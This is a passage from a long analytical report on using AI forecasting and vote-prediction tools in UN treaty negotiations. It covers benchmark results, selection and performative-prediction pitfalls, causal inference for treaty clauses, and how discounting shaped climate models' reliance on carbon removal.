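| | Small mission, no AI | Small mission, with AI | Large mission, no AI | Large mission, with AI |
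|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 12 | 12 | 60 | 60 |
| Hours of research | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Hours left | 2 | 8 | 50 | 56 |
| Amendments it can prepare | 1 | 8 | 25 | 56 |

The table supports both sides of the argument. The small mission's output rises eightfold while the large one's little more than doubles, so the ratio between them falls from 25 to 7. But the gap between them doubles, from 24 amendments to 48. The small mission also has to read what the large one sends. If it spends 15 minutes on each of the 31 extra amendments, it loses almost eight hours, more than the six that AI saved on research. It could have a model summarise the amendments, but the summary might omit a qualifier that matters to its capital.

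Real delegations wouldn't table amendments simply because they could, since each one uses up goodwill. But large foreign ministries have other advantages. They hold their own records of earlier talks, including what other states said in private, and can search them with tools that no outsider sees. They can also afford specialists to check a model's citations. The UN registry gives everyone the same public texts but doesn't offset the advantage of these private archives.

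The argument that these tools help small delegations is convincing for finding and comparing resolutions, because the registry is free and missions without a research staff gain most from it. The argument is much weaker for generated wording, since time to check and negotiate what everyone produces becomes scarce. Resolution 80/251 asks the Secretary-General for continuing guidance and training on the tools, which should help somewhat. Small states could also share a tool and the people to check it, much as nine governments worked together in Bonn.

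How much small missions gain from the time AI saves depends largely on the deadlines chairs set. If chairs keep the same deadlines, a three-person mission can use the spare hours to consult its capital or look for allies. If they decide that delegations with AI need only two days to comment instead of a week, the mission may end up with less time than before.

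## Predicting whether states will accept a draft

An adoption predictor estimates a draft's chances from records, whereas diplomats ask other delegations. It takes the text of the draft, often with the sponsors' names, the date and states' votes on similar texts. It gives either a probability that the draft will pass or a predicted vote for each state.

Developers can train a statistical model on past drafts labelled with their results, or they can give a language model the draft and tell it to vote as a particular country's representative. How predicted votes translate into a probability of adoption depends on the voting rule. A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members. Suppose Russia and China each have a 30 per cent chance of vetoing a draft that everyone else supports. The draft has a 49 per cent chance of passing if they decide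 independently, and a 70 per cent chance if they always vote the same way. Their real votes are closely linked. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts 69 occasions on which neither voted yes, and no more than eight for any other pair of countries.

Consensus is harder to predict, because one objection can block it. If each of 193 states has a 1 in 200 chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objects is only 38 per cent. A predictor that estimated each state's chance of objecting at 1 in 400 would put the chance of consensus at 62 per cent.

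### UNBench and the constant guess

Liang and colleagues used Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 to build a benchmark called UNBench. Its four tasks require a model to pick a draft's co-sponsor from a short list, vote as a given member, predict whether the draft passes, and write the speech a member would give afterwards. The team tested seven language models and two older text classifiers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best at picking co-sponsors and predicting whether drafts pass.

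High scores on these tasks can mislead, because the Council adopts nearly every draft that reaches a vote. In the adoption task, 1,880 of the 1,978 drafts passed, and in the voting task, 17,020 of the 17,430 votes were in favour.

| Task | GPT-4o | Simple guess |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the co-sponsor from two candidates | 73% right | 50% (at random) |
| Pick the co-sponsor from five candidates | 46% right | 20% (at random) |
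| Predict one member's vote | 92% right | 98% (always "in favour") |
| Predict adoption | 97% right | 95% (always "adopted") |
| Write the member's speech | 0.62 similarity to the real speech | None |

The paper's main text swaps the scores for voting and adoption, so the figures here follow the detailed results in its appendix. Every model predicted votes less accurately than always answering "in favour" would have. The voting task contains only 16 votes against. Because a veto is a vote against, 16 is too few to cover most of the 98 failed drafts, so the task is a poor test of whether a model can foresee opposition.

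A sponsor mainly wants warning of the rare drafts that will fail. Balanced accuracy is a better measure of how well a model provides this than overall accuracy, because it averages the model's success rates on drafts that passed and drafts that failed. A model that always predicts the same outcome has a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Failed drafts caught (%) | Failure warnings that were right (%) |
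|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 82.3 | 66.0 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.6 | 72.4 | 45.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 | 53.0 | 7.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 57.8 | 18.9 | 25.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.7 | 52.9 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.5 | 54.6 | 24.5 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.3 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 7.3 |

These rates fit a test of about 1,000 drafts, of which 53 failed. In such a test, GPT-4o would have caught 35 failures, missed 18 and given 14 false warnings. That makes 32 mistakes, compared with 53 from guessing that every draft would pass. Only the two largest models did better than that guess.

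Some of this accuracy could come from memory, because a model may have read about a vote during training. Liang and colleagues therefore compared drafts from before and after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended. The model's balanced accuracy on votes fell from 68 to 53 per cent on the later drafts, but its score on adoption held steady. However, the adoption figures are hard to reconcile. The overall adoption accuracy can be an average of the scores for the two periods only if at least half the test drafts came after the cutoff, but the dataset has about 64 drafts a year, so fewer than a tenth could have.

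Adding each draft's date to the input raised the share of failures that GPT-4o caught from 66 to 81 per cent. The date may have supplied political context or helped the model recall the event.

### Later tests and a General Assembly pilot

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), the most recent vote simulation, had four models vote as each permanent member on 66 Security Council drafts that had failed. A model gained half a point for each step by which its vote was more supportive than the country's real vote, such as abstaining instead of voting against, and lost half a point for each step by which it was less supportive.

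All four models overestimated the Western members' support. Their net error scores, out of a possible 66, were 16 to 24.5 for the United States, 13 to 21 for the United Kingdom and 13.5 to 19 for France. GPT-4o-mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, but the other three models stayed between −5 and +9 for those countries. Opposite errors cancel out in these totals, so a score near zero doesn't show that a model was accurate. Every draft in the test had failed, which would make any predictor that leans towards "in favour" look too optimistic. Still, a sponsor who relied on one of these models could fail to anticipate an American veto.

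The four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the leading models would probably do better. The leading models' training data also contains more about past votes, so a fair test would have to use votes held after that data ends.

The European Parliament offers more contested votes. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites Kreutner and colleagues' simulation of votes there, which scored 0.793 on weighted F1. This measure penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It is hard to know how much skill the result represents without the score from always guessing the same outcome on the same votes.

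The most informative test for the General Assembly is a pilot that the Berlin research institute SWP ran with the German Foreign Office. SWP's *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a model that predicts which states will change their vote when a resolution on the same subject comes up again. The researchers trained it on recurring human-rights resolutions, using past votes, type of government, memberships of international organisations, diplomatic capacity and economic data.

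The researchers then applied the model to a Russian resolution on cybercrime that Germany and its allies opposed. The Assembly had passed the first version in 2018 by 94 votes to 59. For the 2019 vote, the model listed 37 states as likely to change their votes. The researchers removed the United States, Canada and South Korea as obviously implausible. Of the remaining 34 states, 21 changed and 13 didn't, and the model missed another 19 that changed. Overall, it classified 161 of 193 states correctly, compared with 153 for a guess that no state would change its vote.

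The gain in accuracy is small, but the list could still have helped a diplomat decide whom to call. About 62 per cent of the states on the corrected list changed their vote, three times the rate among all members. SWP concluded that the forecasts were feasible but not yet good enough.

### When the forecast becomes the goal

Liang and colleagues suggest that a forecast of failure could prompt a sponsor to lobby earlier, to try to change what states will accept, or to revise the draft so that it asks for something different. Revision is easy to automate. A language model can write 20 versions of a paragraph, a predictor can score each one, and the sponsor can propose the version with the highest score. The predicted probability of adoption then becomes the drafting objective, as total cost was in RAINS.

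Suppose a sponsor has three drafts. The value is what the sponsor gains if the draft passes, and a failed draft is worth nothing.

| Draft | Value if adopted | Probability of adoption | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Choosing by probability selects C, the weakest draft. Choosing by expected value selects A, even though it will probably fail.

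Caution can still be reasonable if failure does harm, such as lost goodwill or a public defeat. If the harm is d, the expected value of a draft with value V and probability p is pV − (1 − p)d. When d is 2, A and B tie at 2.8. When d is above 3, C is the best choice. A sponsor who tables C may therefore have good reasons, but those reasons can't come from the predictor, because it estimates only p.

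Suppose the predictor underrates A because no state has ever proposed anything like it. If it gives A a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, A's expected value drops to 3.0 and the sponsor chooses B. Any estimate below 0.36 has the same effect. The prediction then keeps A from coming to a vote, so the developers get no result with which to correct the error.

Searching through many versions causes a different error. Suppose 20 versions each have a true probability of passing of 0.6, and the predictor's estimates vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.79 on average, so a sponsor who chose that version and relied on its estimate would overstate its probability of passing by about 0.19.

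Calculating expected values also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 40 per cent of drafts given a 0.4 probability of passing do pass. UNBench scores yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't test whether a model's probabilities are calibrated.

### Drafts that leave no record

Sponsors usually drop a draft if private consultations go badly, and an abandoned draft has no voting record. Suppose sponsors circulate 100 drafts, withdraw 40 after consultations and put 60 to a vote, of which 57 pass. The public record shows a success rate of 95 per cent, but only 57 per cent of the original drafts succeeded. A model trained on that record learns only from drafts that survived consultations.

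A new draft that resembles the 40 withdrawn ones may score too high because the model was trained only on texts that survived consultation. The failures on record are also unusual, since sponsors sometimes submit a draft they expect to fail in order to force an opponent to veto it in public. A serious proposal on the same subject may score too low because it resembles those drafts.

A penholder most needs a forecast for the zero draft, before negotiation has changed the text. UNBench pairs voting results with the drafts put to a vote, which have already been negotiated, so a model could score well on it and still be unreliable on zero drafts.

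Most texts adopted by the General Assembly have no recorded vote either. SWP found that, on average, only 23 per cent of resolutions a year were controversial enough for one. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models vote when they represent no country, drew on a UN archive of 5,620 adopted resolutions with recorded votes from regular sessions since 1946. Adoption without a vote shows that no state forced one, but not which states were unhappy or what they got for staying silent.

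Cafiero and colleagues propose that international bodies publish successive drafts, with changes marked, within 6 to 12 months of the end of talks. This would give developers much better data on what states rejected during the talks, though it wouldn't capture ideas that a sponsor dropped after a phone call.

### How states could mislead a predictor

A state that knows others are predicting its vote has a reason to appear harder to please than it is. In the five-state pollution example, the existing cut is 20 per cent, and the middle state prefers 50 per cent but would accept 80. If it misleads the penholder, so that the penholder's model estimates its preference at 40, the penholder will offer only 60, which is 20 points closer to the state's actual preference.

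A state risks more by bluffing with votes than with words. To seem to prefer a cut of 40, the state might have to vote against a cut of 70, even though it likes that cut better than the existing rule. Predictors that rely on speeches and social media should therefore be easier to fool than those that rely on votes.

Even a recent vote doesn't reliably predict how a state will vote next. Ten states that supported the cybercrime resolution in committee in November 2019 abstained or were absent when the full Assembly voted in December. SWP warns that states sometimes deliberately send misleading signals, and that a model trained on past patterns can't anticipate real surprises.

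Diplomats have always bluffed, and experienced ones allow for it. The new risk is that if many delegations use the same prediction tool, one well-placed signal could mislead all of them at once.

### What delegations and secretariats use

There is little public evidence that any delegation relies on an adoption predictor in live talks. In 2022, SWP found no reliable sign that anyone was using AI systematically in diplomatic negotiations. The best-documented tools since then do related but simpler jobs. Osborn, chief data officer of the US State Department bureau that handles the UN, describes the bureau's work in *Toward Data-Informed Multilateral Diplomacy*. It has dashboards showing how often countries vote alike and an AI application that flags wording the United States opposes in draft resolutions. The bureau also tried to learn from its cables how well its lobbying worked, but the embassies'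 accounts of the results were too poor to analyse.

The State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) includes models that forecast wars and mass killings but none that predict UN votes. It also omits the application that Osborn describes, so a tool's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the department doesn't have it. Northeastern University's *Global Consensus Toolkit* lets users explore 20 years of UN votes. It shows only past behaviour, but it could help a small mission make its own forecast.

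In November 2026, a Russian foreign ministry official listed the UN Secretariat's uses of AI as translation, meeting summaries, drafting and editing, document analysis and search (Verpeta, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). The list did not include vote prediction.

More ambitious uses are still proposals. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández, a diplomat who has built experimental simulations of embassies, suggests testing a draft on simulated delegations and revising the phrases that trigger objections before tabling it. Pérez-Hernández stresses that this would show what delegations did in similar situations and would not be a prediction. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, goes further and imagines a system advising that a particular package of concessions "increases the likelihood of a deal by 34 percent". The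 number is invented, and no published test shows that a model can estimate such an effect.

Governments may be using better tools in secret. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, argue that the most consequential uses of AI in foreign policy are the least visible, because states hide their methods and suppliers have commercial reasons to stay quiet. They screened 79,954 research records and found only 12 relevant evaluation papers. Cafiero and colleagues suggest registering forecasts before talks end and scoring them afterwards. Registering them early also ensures that the result wasn't in the model's training data.

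## Why an accurate forecast can mislead a drafter

Scoring forecasts against events shows whether a forecaster correctly predicted what happened. A drafter deciding whether to include a clause needs to know what the clause would change, and a forecaster with a perfect record of predicting events can still be wrong about that.

### Three questions about one clause

A delegate considering a clause that bans dumping waste at sea could ask how many states will dump waste next year, or how many of the states that adopt the clause will do so. The delegate could also ask how many states would dump waste if every state adopted the clause, compared with how many would if none did. Only this comparison measures the clause's effect.

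Let X be a state's adoption of the clause, and let Y be a breach, which here means doing what the clause forbids, whether or not the state has adopted it. P(Y|X) is the probability of a breach among states that chose to adopt the clause. P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of a breach if states were made to adopt it, whatever they would have chosen. The two would be equal if states adopted clauses at random, but governments tend to adopt the clauses they expect to keep.

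Suppose 50 states have high capacity to enforce rules and 50 have low capacity. The breach rate is 10 per cent for high-capacity states and 40 per cent for low-capacity states, whether or not they adopt.

| | Adopters | Breaches by adopters | Non-adopters | Breaches by non-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High capacity | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Low capacity | 10 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| All states | 50 | 8 (16%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

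Adopters breach at less than half the rate of the others, yet the clause does nothing. Its effect becomes clear if each group's breach rate is weighted by the group's share of all 100 states, instead of its share of the adopters:

P(breach | do(adopt)) = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

The same calculation for not adopting also gives 25 per cent.

A forecaster who predicts a 16 per cent breach rate among adopters is exactly right. But a drafter who attributes the 18-point gap between adopters and non-adopters to the clause would expect nine fewer breaches if the other 50 states joined. The number of breaches would not change, and the rate among adopters would rise from 16 to 25 per cent, as if the treaty had weakened. If capacity makes states comply, paying for inspectors in the low-capacity states could prevent up to 15 breaches.

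Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, have the same problem when the bets are about what will happen if a policy passes. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, so the difference in death rates doesn't measure the vitamin's effect.

### Who signs the IMF's Article VIII

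Members of the International Monetary Fund that sign Article VIII of its treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) examined yearly records for up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of cases (350 of 1,354) and non-signatories in 76 per cent (1,326 of 1,746).

Much of this 50-point gap opened before the legal obligation began. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so it helped select signatories that already complied.

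Beth Simmons had earlier allowed for measurable differences between countries and estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also tried to correct for causes that cannot be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to sound policy, and the estimate fell to 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the drop came from other changes in statistical method, such as how von Stein allowed for time. When they held those constant, the correction for selection lowered the estimate only from 16 to 13 points. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

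They also argue that a treaty can constrain its members even if the governments that join were already more likely to comply. A government may remove restrictions because it plans to sign, in which case some of the change before signature is an effect of the treaty. The disputed estimates range widely and depend on how recently a country had restrictions, but even the 27-point estimate is little more than half the raw gap.

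### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can also mislead because people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they predict. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose a treaty secretariat publishes a yearly forecast of non-compliance. Governments that expect others to cheat are less willing to bear the costs of complying, so in percentage points:

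non-compliance = 20 + 0.5 × forecast

If the secretariat forecasts 20, the outcome is 30. If it then forecasts 30, the outcome is 35. Each time it updates the forecast to match the last result, the error halves, and the forecast approaches 40. At 40, the forecast is exactly right, because the outcome is 20 + 20 = 40. But if governments had expected full compliance, the outcome would have been 20, so the forecast accounts for half the non-compliance it correctly predicts.

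The secretariat's record can't show this, because once the forecast settles at 40 per cent, neither the forecast nor the outcome varies. The record would look better every year over the decades that a clause may last. Negotiators reviewing the clause could conclude that 40 per cent non-compliance is unavoidable and weaken the obligation.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if retraining it on the results of its own use would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the 0.5 in the equation were above 1, each update would increase the error. A stable model isn't always accurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest expected error.

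Forecasters can even improve their accuracy by influencing the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a version with invented numbers, the chance of heads is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 62.5 matches the chance it produces. A forecast of 66.7 has a smaller expected squared error, because it raises the true chance to 63.3 and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning about a population and steering it, and a forecaster who is paid for accuracy has a reason to do both.

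A forecast can also defeat itself. Suppose that a worrying forecast leads governments to pay for inspections, so that:

non-compliance = 60 − 0.5 × forecast

The self-consistent forecast is again 40. A forecast of 60 would lower non-compliance to 30, so it would miss by 30 points but do more good than the accurate forecast. Under both equations, a secretariat that publishes 40 is right every year, so it cannot tell from its record which equation applies. Publishing a higher number would worsen compliance under one and improve it under the other.

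Sometimes no forecast can be right. For example, governments might pay for inspections only when forecast non-compliance is above 50, and actual non-compliance might be 10 with inspections and 70 without them. Any forecast up to 50 then leads to 70, and any higher forecast leads to 10.

### Old data and long-lived clauses

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one set of rules can change under another, because people adjust their plans to the new rules. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Suppose several countries imposed a 10 per cent tariff on waste imports for a year, and imports fell by 20 per cent, partly because some traders delayed shipments until the tariff ended. If a treaty made the tariff permanent, those traders would have no reason to wait, and imports might fall by only 5 per cent.

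A model trained on the temporary tariffs could predict the next temporary tariff very well and still be wrong about the treaty. The plastics tool's baseline has the same weakness, because it comes from years without a treaty. The problem is greatest for clauses meant to last decades, because companies will build factories and governments will write budgets around them. Negotiators who fix a percentage for 30 years are assuming that people will respond to it much as they responded to earlier rules. Those who set the detailed seabed payments in 1982 had even less evidence, since nobody had yet mined the seabed commercially.

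According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose countries that collect more of their plastic waste have had cleaner rivers, partly because their governments also run good landfills. A treaty then requires every party to collect 40 per cent of its plastic waste by weight. A ministry can meet the target most cheaply by collecting heavy waste in cities, leaving light packaging to blow into rivers elsewhere. A forecast that the treaty would raise the collection rate would be accurate, but the rivers might be no cleaner.

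The longer a target stays in force, the more time ministries and companies have to find easy ways to meet it without achieving its purpose. The state that must meet the target often also reports the figures, which makes this harder to notice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. A published forecast can change behaviour even if nobody has made it a target.

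### Ways to estimate what a clause would cause

Experiments deal with selection. If coin tosses had decided which of the 100 states adopted the clause, adopters and non-adopters would have included similar numbers of low-capacity states and breached at similar rates. Nobody can assign whole treaties at random, but parties could randomise parts of their implementation. If a fund can afford inspectors for only half of the ports that need them, a lottery could decide which ports get them first. The result would be convincing for those ports over the next few years but less convincing over the next 30, because shipping companies would adapt.

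Natural experiments use rules or accidents that work somewhat like a lottery. If a fund pays for inspectors only in states below a certain income, researchers can compare states just below the line with those just above it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, but the result may not apply to much richer or poorer states. With fewer than 200 states in the world, there may be too few near the line to compare.

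Structural models are the usual response to the Lucas critique. They calculate what people would do from their costs and aims instead of extending past behaviour, because a new rule should leave those costs and aims unchanged. The MIT seabed model did part of this, since it could calculate a miner's return under a royalty that nobody had charged. But the modeller has to assume what people want and how much they know, and past data may not expose a mistake.

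Forecasters can also make a separate forecast for each decision. In the inspections example, "70 per cent without inspections and 10 per cent with them" is correct whichever option governments choose. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this solves the problem if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and no hidden cause affects both. The paper's example is Covid-19, where a forecast of rising cases can lead to social distancing that keeps cases low. With treaties, the first condition would fail if the 70 per cent figure itself persuaded governments that cheating was normal, and the separate forecasts could then be wrong.

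Such forecasts are also hard to check, because only one decision gets made. A forecaster who wanted inspections could predict 95 per cent non-compliance without them, and once governments had paid for the inspections, nobody could test the prediction. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual scoring methods generally fail to reward correct forecasts in these settings. One of their solutions, which works only under certain conditions, ties the forecaster's score to how well the decision-maker fares.

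### How well AI systems forecast events

AI systems now forecast many events about as well as very good human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that equalled superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test. The system did worse than prediction markets on a harder set of questions, but combining its forecasts with market prices gave better results than the prices alone.

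By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute had last collected human forecasts in 2024 and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the humans worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, and that the AI systems may be copying market prices.

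A newer contest doesn't rely on an old human baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best AI systems, a difference that is not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

### Does this skill carry over to policy effects?

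Recent models can forecast the effects of some policies too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, then compared the models' forecasts with results that appeared after their training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome.

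| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

This is a considerable improvement on both simple guesses. However, 37 of the 39 papers that Vivalt first selected used some form of randomisation. A randomised trial separates an intervention's effect from the characteristics of the people who would have chosen it, so a model that predicts the trial's result is predicting a causal effect. Records of treaty members don't separate the two, so a model that has learned from them may repeat the 16-versus-34 mistake even if it predicts trial results well.

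In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested the carry-over more directly with simulated worlds, which they could replay 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. In a strategy game, they told models one true fact about the future and asked for new forecasts. The models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and none beat a simple baseline that ignored the fact. In a simulated epidemic, the researchers instead told models that part of the population would receive a vaccine, and all 23 models in the analysis beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

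More capable models generally forecast the vaccine's results better. Across the 17 models that also had ForecastBench scores, the correlation between forecasting real events and forecasting infections under vaccination was 0.45, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.88. The two skills probably overlap, but 17 models are too few to establish this.

Results from simulated people are less encouraging. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to imitate 59,508 participants in climate experiments across 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions did, but their errors in estimating the experiments' effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that best matched people's answers made the estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

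Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, found a similar split in vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden. Models trained on a small pilot sample from each trial reproduced vaccination rates well. But in Sweden, a cash payment raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the remaining participants, while models trained only on the pilot estimated an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. The pilot itself had shown 1.6, so the models largely copied its error.

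A model can forecast events well and still predict a policy's effects badly, partly because of how forecasts are scored. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, runs from 0 to 1 for a yes-or-no event. If a policy changes vaccination by 5 percentage points, a model that forecasts whether individuals get vaccinated could miss that effect entirely and worsen its score by only about 0.002.

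Both studies used models much weaker than the best of late 2026 and had them imitate individuals, whereas Vivalt asked models to predict the effect directly. Either difference could explain why Vivalt's results are better. A ministry with access to a current model should probably ask it to predict the effect directly rather than have it simulate thousands of citizens.

Treaty drafters often need to apply a finding from one country or period to another, which is harder. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) showed 19 models the result of one study, then asked whether a policy's effect in a related published study was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant. Average accuracy was 75 per cent overall but 44 per cent when the two studies had different results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81 per cent on those cases. Three economists who answered a small sample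 of the same kind of question got 47 per cent right.

Across the benchmark's tasks, the models correctly identified only 19 per cent of results that were not statistically significant. This weakness matters for treaties because, according to research cited in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, they have often fallen short of their intended outcomes, except in trade and finance. A model that rarely predicts "no effect" would be a poor guide to the clause in the 100-state example, where "no effect" is the correct answer.

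## Options left out of the model: climate scenarios and carbon removal

The plastics tool could not represent many of the disputes in the talks. Climate policy is the best-studied case of models narrowing the options in this way. Critics argue that a family of economic models steered governments towards a carbon removal technology that barely existed and away from other ways of limiting warming.

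The models' results reach governments mainly through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its principles require it to be relevant to policy without favoring particular policies. It publishes long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers, and diplomats mostly quote the summaries.

### How a model finds the cheapest path

Like RAINS, most of these climate models search for the lowest-cost way to meet a target. They cover the world's energy, farming and land use, usually up to 2100. Modellers often turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide (CO₂) the world can emit without exceeding that limit.

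In a simplified form, let eₜ be emissions in year t without climate policy, aₜ the emissions that the world avoids, rₜ the CO₂ that it removes from the air, Cₜ the cost of doing both, δ the discount rate and B the budget. The problem is then:

Minimise Σₜ Cₜ(aₜ, rₜ) / (1 + δ)ᵗ

subject to Σₜ (eₜ − aₜ − rₜ) ≤ B, where the sum runs to 2100.

The constraint applies only to the total in 2100, so a plan can exceed the budget for decades and remove the excess later. Modellers call this overshoot. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, a plan that emits 1,400 billion by 2070 and then removes a net 400 billion meets the constraint just as well as one that never passes 1,000. The first plan leads to a hotter mid-century, but these calculations typically leave out the damage from the extra heat.

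Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) fits this problem very well. Crops absorb CO₂ as they grow, a power station burns them, and equipment captures the CO₂ from the chimney for burial underground. In the model, BECCS supplies energy and removes CO₂. The removals can offset emissions from sectors that are hard to clean up, such as aviation and cement.

### What discounting does

The discount rate δ gives less weight to later costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of CO₂ now costs $100, and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300.

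| Discount rate | Avoid a tonne now | Remove a tonne in 50 years, at today's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $300 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰ = $26 |
| 2% | $100 | $300 ÷ 1.02⁵⁰ = $111 |

The cheapest plan depends on the discount rate, even when the technology and its price stay the same. Above about 2.2 per cent, for example at 5 per cent, it is cheaper to emit a tonne now and remove it later, while at lower rates, such as 2 per cent, it is cheaper to avoid emitting it.

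*The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect in WITCH, a full-scale model that has supplied scenarios to the IPCC. The results below are for a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, with both BECCS and direct air capture (machines that filter CO₂ from the air) available.

| Result | 5% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
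|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2020, per tonne | $21 | $55 |
| Carbon price in 2100, per tonne | $1,093 | $289 |
| Year in which net emissions reach zero | 2072 | 2079 |
| Overshoot as a share of the budget | 46% | 16% |

The lower rate reduces net removal over the century by about 300 billion tonnes. It also delays net zero by seven years, because larger early cuts leave less CO₂ to remove later, so emissions don't have to fall below zero as soon.

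Discounting has much less effect on the overshoot if the model contains no removal technology. In that case, each extra percentage point on the discount rate raised the overshoot by 1.6 points, compared with 11.7 points when both technologies were available.

The detailed models use discount rates of around 5 to 6 per cent, in line with market interest rates, while surveys of experts suggest 2 to 3 per cent for problems like climate change. Emmerling and colleagues favour the lower range, partly because a high rate shifts the work to later generations. The higher range is also defensible, because companies that build power stations do pay market rates, and each model uses a single rate both to simulate their investments and to weigh costs across generations. The choice changes the amount of carbon removal by hundreds of billions of tonnes, yet Emmerling and colleagues note that modellers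 hardly discuss it when they turn temperature targets into pathways.

### How much removal the scenarios contained

The scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C implied removing between 260 and 1,080 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 2020 to 2100, according to *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (Hansson, Anshelm and colleagues, 2021). Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) alone accounted for an average of 550 billion tonnes in the second half of the century, although it was still at the demonstration stage.

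*Opening Up the Climate Policy Envelope*, a 2018 essay by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. in *Issues in Science and Technology*, cites the climate researcher Glen Peters, who found bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) in 78 of the 80 policy scenarios in a new set prepared for the IPCC's next full assessment. The essay adds that full deployment of BECCS would need land one and a half times the size of India.

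In 2020, Workman, Dooley and colleagues compared the scenarios' use of BECCS, up to 15 billion tonnes a year, with actual removal of "less than a few thousand tonnes" a year. The second figure may well be too low, but even from 3 million tonnes a year, capacity would have had to grow 5,000-fold to reach 15 billion.

The models also covered few other ways of removing carbon. Hansson and colleagues cite a finding that only 0.1 per cent of the scenarios with the strictest targets included any removal method besides BECCS and planting trees. Two years later, Fuhrman, Bergero and colleagues still found only a few methods in the models that climate negotiators rely on (*Diverse carbon dioxide removal approaches could reduce impacts on the energy–water–land system*, 2023).

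### How the lowest pathway entered the IPCC's set

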